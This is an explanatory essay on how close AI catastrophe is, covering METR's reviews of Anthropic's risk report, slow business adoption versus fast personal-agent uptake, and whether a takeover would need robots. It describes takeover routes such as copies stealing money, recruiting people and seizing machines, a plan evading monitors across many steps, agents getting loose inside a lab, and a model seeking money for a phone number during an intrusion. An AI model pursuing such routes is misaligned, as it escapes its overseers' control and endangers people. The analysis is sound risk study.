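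People were still arguing in December about whether the emergency had been real, the question Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A week without mass attacks can't settle it, because either good preparation or an exaggerated threat could explain the quiet. The scare also did some damage without any break-ins when Japanese banks took services offline.

Last-mile friction also slows defenders, because installing a fix on a working system is a deployment that needs testing, permission and somebody's time. A hospital or bank can't risk a repair that breaks its software, while an attacker loses little when an attack fails. Whittaker expects repairs to PHP to continue for a long time because it is built into so much other software. Friction adds to the danger when it slows defenders but not attackers.

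### Why METR judged the risk low

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

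The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access to private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

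An engineer could fairly cite METR to support the view that catastrophe was not close in July, but METR's reason, limited ability, is less helpful to the argument from cars. Waymo's cars could drive long before the company could offer a service, and friction caused the delay. If limited ability is what keeps an AI from causing a catastrophe, that protection lasts only until the AI becomes capable enough, and the time horizons METR measures have been doubling every few months.

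The engineers' argument is stronger where a catastrophe would take many steps. If a plan has 50 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting a person who can stop it, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. OpenAI's 54 days suggest that 5% may be too high where monitoring is poor. At 1% per step, the plan would go unnoticed about 60% of the time. So the protection from having many steps depends heavily on monitoring, which companies and governments can change.

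### Twenty years for software

Most of what people expect from AI, good or bad for their jobs, requires someone to adopt it. In August 2026 Brooks described four time scales that he thinks people confuse:

- New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. Researchers published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, and deep learning took over image recognition in 2012.
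- Hype can go from nothing to the sides of buses in months. He saw this happen with advertisements for AI agents in San Francisco.
- Adoption at scale usually takes software 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale, as with electricity in homes or shipping containers.

Brooks's main software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Linux, a free version, appeared in 1991. All computer science students knew of Linux within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but businesses are slow to adopt it because they wait to see how others get on or don't want to change how they work. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from Brooks's own research, a method for robots to map their surroundings that he and a French team each presented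 in 1985. It took about 30 years to start becoming practical.

When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". That dismisses the question too quickly, because Brooks chose his examples for being slow, and Linux had to displace systems that already did the same job. A fair test would use software products chosen without regard to how quickly they were adopted.

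American businesses look closer to his timetable than enthusiasts might expect. A quarter of them used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. ChatGPT had been out for four years, so even if the overall share started from zero and rose in a straight line, it would take 16 years from ChatGPT's release to reach every business. Use within firms is often shallow. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

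In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of that transformation will depend on changes in people and organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on work that a machine can check and on open-ended work, which is consistent with Narayanan's account of Moravec's paradox. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want institutions to reform but don't conclude that slow institutions will keep people safe.

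### Ten million agents in six weeks

Individuals adopt AI much faster, so Brooks's figure of 20 years is a poor guide to products such as chatbots and personal agents. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release, and OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, its personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

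Individuals can take up software agents quickly even while companies adopt them slowly. A person can open an account in five minutes and stop using it the next day, but a company that hands its billing to an agent has to redesign the work, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Most economic forecasts depend mainly on how quickly companies adopt agents.

Whether slow adoption protects against harm depends on the source of the harm. It gives no protection against a criminal who uses an agent, because a criminal is an individual user with no legal department to consult. It gives more protection against an AI that abuses a position of trust, because a system that no utility has put in charge of its equipment would have to break in first. Personal agents blur this distinction, because people grant them access quickly and individually, and millions can give software access to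 their money long before most businesses do. OpenAI's version, Dots, can send email and buy things through whatever accounts its users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

The companies that build AI are also among its fastest adopters. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, or from agents that get loose inside a lab, as happened at OpenAI, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy hardly matters.

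### Would a catastrophe need robots?

Engineers who work with machines often make the simpler objection that software can't hurt many people without hands. Robot hands are still poor and humanoid robots do only narrow jobs, so a catastrophe that requires either is probably years away.

The most careful published version of this case is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate overheating of the climate. They found that each would be extremely difficult, though they could not rule out extinction. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An AI would also have to gain control of important physical systems, get people to help it without being found out, and keep running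 with nobody left to maintain it.

Supply chains protect people most at that last requirement. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Making an advanced chip takes thousands of skilled technicians, as well as machines and materials from several continents. An AI that destroyed these supply chains would soon stop running, unless robots could do the work.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He argued that these copies would not need bodies at first to defeat humanity, because they could earn or steal money, recruit people through pay or persuasion, and take control of existing machines.

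Each of these has some precedent. Waymo's service already depends on gig workers to shut car doors, so paying people to do physical tasks for a software system is an ordinary business practice. Hackers have done physical damage through existing equipment. In December 2015, a group that Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Agents may soon be able to operate more machines, as Anthropic is previewing a standard for them to control devices in research laboratories and factories.

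The same precedents show how physical limits help. The Ukrainian companies sent staff to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, and most customers had it back within about six hours. Lack of money was also an obstacle in one of the intrusions that Anthropic found. Its model tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. It found a free alternative and continued, but an AI that can't raise so little money is far from being able to hire many people.

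Karnofsky's argument is about far more capable AI, so the failure doesn't refute it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because they have different catastrophes in mind. RAND asks what it would take to kill everyone and leave the AI running. But an attack that blacked out several countries for weeks could kill a great many people without robots, and an AI that caused it by mistake, or on behalf of a human, would not need a plan for its own survival. Supply chains give no protection against such an attack because they are among its targets.

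An AI's dependence on human technicians protects against a permanent takeover, but this protection may be temporary. The AI would have a reason to keep the technicians alive and at work, and could wait for better robots. Those robots would have to run power stations and chip factories, where people can arrange the surroundings to suit machines, as BMW did for Figure's humanoids. They could therefore arrive well before a robot that can hang up a shirt in an untidy bedroom.
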